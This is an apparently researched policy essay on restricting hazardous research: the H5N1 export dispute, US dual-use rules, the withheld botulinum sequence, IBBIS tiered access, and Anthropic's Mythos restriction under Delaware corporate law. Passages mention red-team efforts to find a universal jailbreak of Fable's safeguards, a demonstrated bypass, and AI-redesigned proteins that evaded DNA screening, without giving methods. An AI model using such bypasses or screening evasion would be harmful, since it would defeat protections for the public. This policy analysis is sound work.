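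Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. But anyone who deliberately exported the information without a licence risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest, and on 27 April 2012 the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, Henk Bleker, granted the licence. Bleker said he had weighed the benefits and risks, paying particular attention to health, safety and the freedom to research and publish.

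Erasmus continued to dispute the requirement. The regulation exempted information already in the public domain. It also exempted "basic scientific research", which it defined as work not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied, because other scientists had already described the methods and the team only wanted to understand how the virus could spread.

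On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland rejected both arguments. It interpreted the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons. It reasoned that the team had identified new genetic changes, and took Science's willingness to publish the paper as further evidence that the results were new. The court also considered producing an airborne virus a practical goal, and held that individual researchers could not decide whether their own work was basic research. If they could, the court thought, the Netherlands could not meet its obligation under a United Nations resolution to stop the spread of biological weapons.

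In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that judgment on procedural grounds. It held that Fouchier had no loss to remedy, since he had applied for a licence and received it, and that the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government was entitled to require a licence.

In *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015), a written exchange in the Dutch parliament, the health minister said that the ruling left export controls in place. Researchers still had to check whether they needed a licence before they published. The minister added that the controls were not a ban on publication, because officials weighed each application.

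Van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, explained in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) that a scientist who wanted a court to settle the question would have to sue before applying for a licence. A journal might have lost interest in the paper by the time the case ended. Van der Bruggen also regretted that the government had rejected the Dutch academy of sciences' proposal for a permanent, independent commission to advise researchers. According to the arms control researcher Héau (2025), European governments still had difficulty applying export controls to universities ten years after the appeal.

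In the Dutch case, Fouchier's best argument for publishing was that the research would help with surveillance and vaccines, but his best argument against needing a licence was that it had no specific practical aim. Van der Bruggen thought that Fouchier's statements on this were "not so coherent". A European AI charity could have the same difficulty if it defended a model to its regulator as a practical benefit to the public but described it to export officials as basic research. The American exemption depends more on openness, so an American developer could lose it by withholding the work.

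### American policy from 2012 to 2026

The H5N1 papers had reached the journals before the government noticed the danger, so later American policies aimed to find such projects earlier. Under the first, dated 28 March 2012, federal agencies had to review the biological research they funded. The policy applied to seven types of experiment involving any of the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a list. If a project could directly help someone cause serious harm, the agency had to agree a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk.

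The plan could cover how the researchers would publish their results. If the plan was not enough, the agency was to consider asking them to remove details, classifying the research, or ending its funding. NIH reviewed 381 projects at outside institutions and 404 of its own, and found that ten needed such a plan. Seven of the ten involved flu.

In September 2014 the government completed a second policy, first proposed in February 2013, that gave universities and other research institutions their own duties to identify hazardous projects and manage the risks. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for certain experiments on flu and two coronaviruses, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and flu samples. The 2024 policy combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic.

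President Trump changed the government's approach in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292. The following month NIH issued instructions for terminating or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" research, a term for experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. On 28 July 2026 the government released a replacement for the 2024 policy. The new policy bans federal funding for this research and for some research abroad, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

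The new policy also relies less on a fixed list of pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that officials are to consider what a project could lead to. Some projects will need an independent assessment, and institutions have new duties to certify and report their work. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Infectious disease experts told the magazine that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

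### Withholding as an exception

The 2012 policy treated withholding as an exception to a general rule of openness. An existing presidential directive said that the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted, with classification as the proper way to restrict them in the rare cases that required it. An agency could also ask researchers to remove details, but only after judging other precautions insufficient. Removing the details would reduce a risk created by the research, but the policy did not treat the omission as the benefit the public had paid for. The 2014 and 2024 policies kept the same general approach of preserving the benefits of research while managing its risks.

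The board's attempt to arrange limited access is consistent with this. In both decisions, it wanted people with a legitimate need to receive sensitive findings because it did not think secrecy alone would protect public health. When nobody could make that arrangement work, the majority supported publishing partly because it feared losing the benefits.

Dutch export law was stricter, because a scientist who was refused a licence would have had to withhold the paper from journals outside the EU. Withholding it would have satisfied export law but would not have shown that the research had benefited anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closer to making withholding a duty. Article III forbids countries to transfer biological agents for use as weapons, or to help anyone acquire them. But Article X requires them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of biological knowledge for peaceful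 purposes. Both articles bind governments rather than individual researchers.

In a statement on the 2026 policy carried by VOA, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the government had a duty to keep Americans safe and should not pay for research that might endanger them. This is a duty to prevent harm, which the government performs as a funder by refusing to pay for the most dangerous experiments. That reasoning would not help a developer that has already built a hazardous model much, because it implies that the public would have been safer if nobody had built the model.

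## Hazardous biological data held back or shared with vetted users

In 2012 American officials could not find a way to publish the H5N1 papers while sharing the dangerous details only with people who needed them. Scientists have since published at least two papers without the hazardous part. In 2013 a state laboratory in California described a new toxin without giving its genetic sequence. In 2025 researchers from Microsoft and other organisations published a study of gaps in the screening of DNA orders, and gave the most sensitive material to a nonprofit to share with approved applicants.

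### The botulinum sequence

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists had antitoxins for all seven known types. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type, in a sample from a sick baby, that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The Journal of Infectious Diseases normally made authors deposit gene sequences in a public database, but it waived the rule at Arnon's request because the sequence might help someone make a weapon.

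The journal said the authors would withhold the sequence "until appropriate countermeasures were developed". Korch (2014) quotes this statement in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. The health reporter Helen Branswell wrote that the journal planned to add the sequence to the scientific record once an antitoxin existed.

In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues praised the journal and the authors for acting responsibly. But they asked how other scientists would get the data to check the work and develop antidotes, who counted as a responsible scientist, and whether the restriction had an end date. Nobody had settled these questions, so in practice Arnon decided who could study the toxin.

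According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011 so it could test whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. Officials from several agencies repeated the request at a meeting in May 2012. That September, an NIH official warned Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the unproductive conversations continued. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers appeared.

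Arnon refused other scientists too. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence and said that even part of it would have helped laboratories worldwide diagnose patients poisoned by the toxin. Rummel said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Johnson (2014), who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, questioned whether the toxin was a new type in a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*. Johnson argued that nobody could evaluate the discovery while other laboratories lacked the materials and data.

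According to NPR, the editors replied to Johnson's letter that they had never meant to keep useful information from reputable scientists and had expected the strains and data to be shared. A reviewer had warned them before publication that a paper without the sequence had "little value for medicine, public health or biodefense efforts". The reviewer agreed that immediate release was too risky, but suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. Fouchier, who had led the Dutch H5N1 study, also thought the authors could have waited. The editors decided scientists needed to know about the toxin promptly.

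The decision to withhold the sequence rested with the scientist who had made the discovery and the journal that wanted to publish it. Two statements wrongly suggested that the government had been involved. A commentary in the journal said that a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts, and the California department told the media that it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies. Korch, an official at the federal health department, replied that government representatives had not seen the manuscripts or recommended withholding the sequence, and that the government had no authority to approve or block their submission.

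Once the CDC had the strain, it found within a year that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) that the new toxin was a natural hybrid of two known ones, and that the part antibodies recognise closely resembled that of a type the antitoxin already covered. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published the full results in June 2015 (Maslanka, Lúquez and colleagues, *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H*).

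By then, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already published the sequence. They did so in December 2014 after consulting the CDC, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*. Federal scientists, rather than Arnon or the journal, had in effect judged that the condition for release was met, based on preliminary results that outsiders could not yet read.

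Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that Arnon's team had used an older military antitoxin that was less potent than the current one. If so, a single test of the current product could have corrected the mistake before the papers came out. A treatment's effectiveness is also partly a matter of degree. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* describes later tests in which the amount of antitoxin required varied widely. A developer that promises to release a model "once safeguards work" would likewise need to say how well they must work and who will decide.

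The findings changed how experts saw the restriction, but not all of them rejected it. Paul Keim had chaired the American advisory board during the H5N1 dispute and signed the editorial praising the journal. In 2015 he still thought that publishing the warning and withholding the dangerous details from the public had been right. But he thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and could have received the sequence under confidential agreements. He also called it unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional or commercial motives".

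In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) went further, suggesting that the secrecy may have increased the risk. It severely limited how many research groups could work on a treatment and delayed the discovery that one already existed. The restriction therefore obstructed the research needed to meet the condition for lifting it.

Arnon's caution looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. If the antitoxin had really failed, publishing the sequence could have helped an attacker when doctors had no treatment. Leonard Smith, an army scientist who wished he had received the strain two years earlier, still said he respected Arnon's judgment. On the evidence available in 2013, charity trustees who withheld such a sequence from the public would probably have acted within their discretion. They would have found it much harder to justify withholding it from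 the CDC, which had the expertise to check whether the danger was real. An AI developer would repeat Arnon's mistake if it kept a model secret until defences improved but let no outside expert test those defences against the model.

### Tiered access through IBBIS

Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones. In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the companies' software often failed to recognise them. They warned the companies privately and worked with them on improvements. In about July 2024 the team disclosed the problem to the industry's international consortium and shared details of the updated software.

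Wittmann and colleagues published the study in Science in October 2025. Horvitz (2025) explains in *When AI Meets Biology* that they had delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the improvements. Security researchers often keep software flaws confidential in the same way until a repair is available. The condition for disclosing the study was easier to meet than the one in California because the people who needed to make the repair had the information from the start.

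On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had an initial fix within a week or two, but that the team then spent up to two years working out how to release its findings responsibly. Some experts wanted full disclosure, while others feared that the details would help attackers. When the team submitted a version with some details removed, Science's reviewers asked it to restore some of them.

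The journal *Science* normally requires authors to make all their data and code public, but it allows exceptions for security (*Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals*, 2025). The authors proposed giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from biology, and the journal accepted. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. Unlike the editors in the botulinum case, *Science*'s editors knew how other researchers would apply for the data before agreeing to leave it out.

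Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the podcast that the authors had sorted the material by asking whether publishing each item would make an attack easier than it already was with public tools. This let them restore much of the information they had left out of a draft released in December 2024.

They divided the rest into three tiers. The least sensitive contains the redesigned protein sequences. The next adds the results of the screening tests on those sequences, and the most sensitive contains the computer code, which would save a user the work of assembling the tools. A researcher can therefore ask for the sequences without getting the code.

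Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Alexanian said the process focuses on "what gets you out" rather than what gets people in. Most applicants should succeed if they have a reason for wanting the data and either belong to a recognised institution or can explain why they do not. This partly answers Racaniello's objection, in the flu dispute, that a list of established experts would leave out unknown scientists with good ideas. IBBIS also tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and invites them to reply if they disagree.

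Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to store the material and run the scheme permanently. The scheme provides for removing restrictions when the risks subside, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. In 2013, Casadevall and colleagues asked how scientists would preserve withheld data for future generations. Arnon's team, fearing hackers, had instead deleted emails that might contain the sequence and kept it off computer hard drives.

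IBBIS is more independent than Arnon was, but not fully independent. Microsoft paid for the scheme, and Alexanian co-authored the study whose data IBBIS holds. Because the endowment is permanent, though, IBBIS does not have to ask Microsoft for money each year. Rejected applicants can reply, but their reply goes to IBBIS rather than to a separate body.

Horvitz and Alexanian described the scheme when it was new and gave no figures for requests or refusals. Such figures would show whether most legitimate applicants succeed, as Alexanian hoped. The reasons for refusal and the time each decision took would also be useful, since a scheme that approved nearly everyone after a year's delay would still obstruct research.

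An outside scientist quoted by Science Media Centre España saw withholding the software from the public as further evidence that this kind of screening is weak, because a strong defence should not depend on attackers' ignorance. The authors partly agreed. Wittmann described screening as one of several defences that society needs, and Alexanian expected AI tools to get better at designing proteins that current methods would miss. But screening companies can still benefit if they use the delay to improve their software.

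James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, another co-author, wanted someone to repeat the study every six months because its AI tools were already two years old. Once better tools are freely available, the withheld code will give an attacker little extra help, and IBBIS should then release it under the authors' test.

### Proposals to grade data and AI tools

The IBBIS scheme covers existing material that its authors chose to restrict. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that governments, research funders and others restrict some data before developers use it to train AI models. Their biosecurity data levels would grade data by risk, much as laboratories grade their physical precautions. The restrictions would cover only a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI easier to misuse. Almost all other biological data would remain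 open, and governments would regularly reassess the limits.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, made a similar proposal for the models themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. Its two principles are that access should depend on how risky a tool is and that security must be balanced against fair access. NTI adds that controlling access makes it harder for users to avoid or remove a tool's other safeguards, which is also a reason for AI developers to keep model weights private.

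Managed access can also open up data that researchers cannot easily use now, as the Engineering Biology Research Consortium argued in a memo on American policy (EBRC, 2026). The consortium pointed out that the United States produces a great deal of biological data, but in separate collections that do not work well together. It proposed federal infrastructure that would make the data easier to use while protecting the dangerous part. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, plans tiered access to its pandemic data and AI tools for users including health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world.

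Scientists already apply for access to some data that is restricted to protect privacy. NIH has proposed a policy specifying which types of data about human research participants must be under controlled access. In 2015, Keim argued that biologists could share dangerous information confidentially because hospitals and banks routinely protect sensitive records. But a leak of hazardous data could harm anyone, whereas a privacy breach mainly harms the people in the records.

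Supporters of open science worry that these controls would slow down or exclude some researchers. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of scientists who develop protein-design software, said that sharing code, model weights and data had sped up the development of new methods, and that open tools had reached scientists without specialised computing skills. These scientists, and those at small or poor institutions, might find it hardest to complete a security application.

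Supporters mainly reply that the restrictions would be narrow. That depends on where the boundary is drawn, and Jaime Yassif of NTI acknowledged that nobody yet knows where it should be. Controls on data about human pathogens might be enough, or they might have to cover much more of biology. Yassif still thought that tiered restrictions would be better than an all-or-nothing rule. But if effective security required broad controls, supporters would have to defend a much greater loss of openness than they now propose.

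Access controls could also slow the response to an emergency. A University of Virginia researcher who admired both proposals asked in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) how the data levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Rummel's complaint about diagnosing botulism shows, on a small scale, what can go wrong when laboratories cannot get a sequence they need. Regular reassessment would help with gradual changes in risk but might be too slow for an outbreak. One solution would be a rule that opened the relevant data as soon as a new pathogen began to spread. Attackers could then read it too, but withholding it would hinder everyone trying to stop a disease that was already circulating.

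### Features of an answerable restriction

A restriction is accountable if outsiders can find out how it works, challenge it and eventually see it end. The two cases suggest that this requires an independent custodian, published criteria for access, a trigger for release, a right to apply and a record of refusals. These would all help people excluded from an AI model, but the law requires very little of this.

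Independence matters most when applicants compete with whoever holds the data. Keim recommended that a third party without a conflict of interest decide who gets access, so that scientists could not use security as an excuse to hold back rivals. An AI company has the same conflict when it decides whether a competitor may test its restricted model. No law required Arnon or Microsoft to hand the decision to someone else, though Microsoft did so voluntarily.

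American law sets criteria for who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, so the California strain could go only to federally vetted researchers. The rules provided no similar route for sharing the sequence. Lewis and colleagues observe that biosecurity policy still concentrates on materials, even though information is increasingly the greater concern. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* makes non-binding recommendations to develop both criteria for removing sensitive details or delaying their release and secure platforms that record who has used the data.

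A trigger for release can be an event, such as the arrival of a proven treatment, or a fixed date. An event can be tied more closely to the danger, but it may never happen, especially if the custodian controls the evidence. A fixed date avoids this problem but might force the release of something still dangerous. Setting a date for an independent review would reduce both risks. The rules on prompt publication for research charities do not specify when hazardous information becomes safe enough to release.

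The right to apply had some legal support in the botulinum case because Arnon worked for a public body. He warned the journal's editors that anyone could request the sequence under California's Public Records Act, and he encouraged them to write an editorial that would help if a legal dispute arose. The Act did not guarantee that people who requested the sequence would get it.

NPR used the same law to obtain the emails in which federal officials had pleaded for the strain, which were close to a record of refusals. A journalist could not use that law to examine decisions made by Microsoft, IBBIS or Anthropic's verification programmes, because they are privately run. IBBIS gives each rejected applicant its reasons, but outsiders would learn about a pattern of refusals only if IBBIS published them or the applicants spoke out.

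According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, American policy makes it harder for officials to fill these gaps because the presidential directive on fundamental research does not allow partial restrictions unless export controls apply. Schemes like the one at IBBIS therefore depend largely on agreements between scientists, journals and custodians. Research funders could make such schemes more binding by writing the five features into their grant conditions, and donors to an AI charity could attach the same conditions to their gifts.

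## Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos

Most of the restrictions on hazardous biological data rested on agreements between scientists, journals and custodians. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors also had to follow a statute when it restricted its Mythos models. That statute makes a decision to withhold a model fairly easy to defend.

### The balancing duty in Delaware

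Under Section 362 of the Delaware Code, a "reduction of negative effects" counts as a public benefit, and keeping a hacking tool from criminals reduces harm to the people whose networks they would have attacked.

The company must also name at least one specific benefit in its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, describes this benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. This wording does not promise anyone access to a model, and "responsible" leaves room to withhold one. A company whose charter promised to distribute AI widely would find it harder to justify restricting a model like Mythos.

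Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the named benefit, but it does not rank or weight them. Its standard of review is lenient, because an informed and disinterested decision stands unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

Two further rules protect directors. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, unless it would in an ordinary company. If directors without a conflict get the balance wrong, this does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter makes it so. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for merely careless decisions, so a stockholder who won a lawsuit would be more likely to get a court order than money.

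Directors owe this duty to the stockholders and the company, not to the public. If Anthropic refused Mythos to a hospital, the board would have to weigh the hospital's interests, but the hospital could not sue if the board weighed them badly. These sections of the code also give no role to an attorney general, who can enforce an American charity's purposes.

Section 366 requires the company to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic's shares now trade on a stock exchange, so a statement sent to every stockholder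 would almost certainly become public, but the board still chooses its own measures. For example, it could count the flaws Mythos had found and leave out the number of applicants the company had turned away.

Under Section 367, stockholders may sue to enforce the balance if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's initial public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Two percent of that is $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and about 24,100 shares at the offer price would meet it. Trading began on 19 November at $111.50 a share, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026), and at that price fewer than 18,000 shares would be enough.

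The listing therefore made it feasible for pension funds and many rich individuals to sue. Anthropic was still private when it first restricted Mythos in April 2026, so a plaintiff then needed the full 2%. New investors also cannot easily challenge earlier decisions. Most suits of this kind are derivative, meaning a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, and section 327 generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares when the company made the decision.

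Companies as large as Anthropic have little experience with the duty. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, names the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among the few publicly traded public benefit corporations, all much smaller than Anthropic. The law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the purpose of the form. Musk offered so much that an ordinary board would have breached its duty by refusing, even if the directors thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's board can consider such doubts. By the same logic, Anthropic's board may forgo the money the company could make by selling Mythos to everyone.

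### From Project Glasswing to Mythos 5.2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.

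Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. The company promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

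Wider release depended on better safeguards, which Anthropic planned to try first on a less risky model. The company also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet security requirements to get access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools, so the enlarged group was still a tiny fraction of those with a good reason to apply.

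Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. Within ten days it released Claude Fable 5, the public version, to hundreds of millions of people. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group, through Glasswing.

The company had evidence for its change of position. It reported that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a way to bypass them for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one, and relied on monitoring to catch it. It judged the remaining risk comparable to that of models already on the market. That may be a lower standard than the one it described on 2 June, and outsiders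 had no say in which standard applied.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Officials did not detail their concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that someone had shown them a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that rival models could also find.

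Anthropic obeyed but objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly around 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department had lifted all the controls by 30 June, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Fable returned the next day with an additional safeguard. The Free Press Journal reported that, according to Anthropic, government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

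For those weeks Anthropic's board had no real choice, and the balancing duty does not require directors to defy the government. Restricting access by nationality is also a poor way to address this kind of danger. Water companies outside the United States needed to repair their software as much as American ones did, and the restriction did not cover American criminals.

Access to the restricted models then became less dependent on invitation. From 6 October, security teams could apply through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and the Glasswing partners moved into one of them. In November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through that programme and a second one for life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.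 It also powers Claude Security, which scans software for flaws and suggests repairs, so customers can benefit from some of the model's work without direct access to the model.

By November, Anthropic was withholding much less than in April. Its own test results give some idea of how much the public still lost. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards activated. For cybersecurity and protein design, it published scores only for Mythos 5.2, so those results can't be used to judge how much the blocks hinder legitimate researchers without special access.

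### Who can hold back a release

Anthropic's directors can lawfully withhold a model, but they do not usually decide alone. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports the process described in the company's share offering documents. Before each release, a specialist team examines whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company then decides case by case and may delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the process.

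Under a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its mission, must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same risk.

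These arrangements are mostly designed to prevent releases that are too risky. They do not require anyone outside management to approve a decision to withhold a model, or to consider what the public loses. Only the balancing duty clearly covers that loss. The statute places that duty on the board, so a plaintiff could try to argue that directors who left the decision to the chief executive had not made an informed decision. Records from the safety committee would probably be the best evidence against that argument.

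Anthropic gave deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of what a public benefit corporation's directors may weigh, but it did not think the corporate form made directors accountable enough. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes the Trust as the main innovation in Anthropic's structure. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and, through a special class of shares, generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. Trust appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview.

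The trustees cannot order Anthropic to release or withhold a model. They can replace directors whose decisions they dislike, which is a powerful but slow threat. The Trust also shares control with the founders, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees joined them. In June, before Anthropic made the filing public, Fortune (2026) described a paper whose authors preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

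Outside stockholders have little chance of enforcing the trust agreement. According to Sharma, they must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. Anthropic planned to offer the public 825 million shares, worth about $68 billion at the offer price, or less than 5% of the whole company. The $2 million threshold in section 367 is far easier to meet, but a suit under that section can enforce only the balancing duty, not the terms of the Trust.

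In February 2026 the company also loosened its own limits on releasing models. Its earlier scaling policy had committed it to stop in certain circumstances whatever its rivals did. The new version calls for a pause only if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe is material. The company reasoned that the strictest precautions would work only if the whole industry adopted them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave another reason, that the old commitment had pressured staff to play down what their models could do.

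That second reason deserves some weight, because a sound decision to withhold a model depends on good tests, and penalizing companies for alarming results may lead to fewer such results. But the change leaves the public relying on the company's judgment. Six weeks later Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview anyway, but it could choose differently with the next model.

Sharma suggests checking whether a company could afford to withhold a model by asking its finance chief to model a 90-day delay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It could survive 90 days without a new model. Several long delays would be harder to afford, since it has to pay for the computing whether or not it releases anything.

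### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic may have served the public in two ways by restricting Mythos. Defenders could use the model to repair software, and attackers would not have it in the meantime. There is evidence of both benefits, but almost all of it comes from Anthropic.

The early examples are persuasive because other people could check them. The developers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg received reports of specific flaws and repaired them. For flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can confirm that it has not changed them. This method provides proof without helping attackers, and a charity that had to satisfy a court about a secret danger might well copy it.

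By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. But finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it, and Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

In April, Anthropic also promised to report on repairs, as far as it could disclose them, but the June announcement did not include the number of flaws fixed. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of the searching made software safer.

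The organisations that Anthropic turned away would benefit little from a long list of unrepaired flaws. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need money and help more than another list of flaws. Anthropic said in June that its partners were using the model to write repairs, and that it planned to shift its own support towards repairs too.

The time available for repairs also matters, and seems short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, rivals would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after the first partners got Mythos Preview. If one of them let anyone download its model, users could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall it.

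The restriction is therefore best understood as a head start of about a year for defenders, which each stronger Mythos model may renew. The benefit depends on what defenders repair in that time. A bank that can install a repair within days gains a lot from a year's warning, but a hospital with old equipment that its supplier no longer updates may gain nothing, and will face the same attackers when a similar model becomes freely available.

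Nobody has shown how many attacks the restriction prevented. The best evidence is indirect. The model could do real damage, and Anthropic kept it from the general public while some owners repaired their systems. This evidence does not show that limiting access to a few hundred organisations did more good than giving it to several thousand would have.

### Publicity, partners and power

A company that says its product is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful the product is. Anthropic had reasons to want that publicity, since it sold other models to the same customers and filed for its public offering less than eight months after announcing Mythos Preview. If publicity was the main purpose, the directors might still have reduced a negative effect, but they would have a weaker claim that they were weighing the public's interests.

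The technical evidence counts against the idea that the danger was invented for publicity. The flaws were real, and the US government later took Anthropic's models seriously enough to cut off foreign access to them. Anthropic also gave up money. It delayed a general release by about two months, and it said that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse had hurt it with those customers. Mowshowitz also mentioned the data rule when discussing the company's slower growth that summer. The free use of Mythos Preview was a smaller sacrifice, worth $100 million, or about 0.6% of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter.

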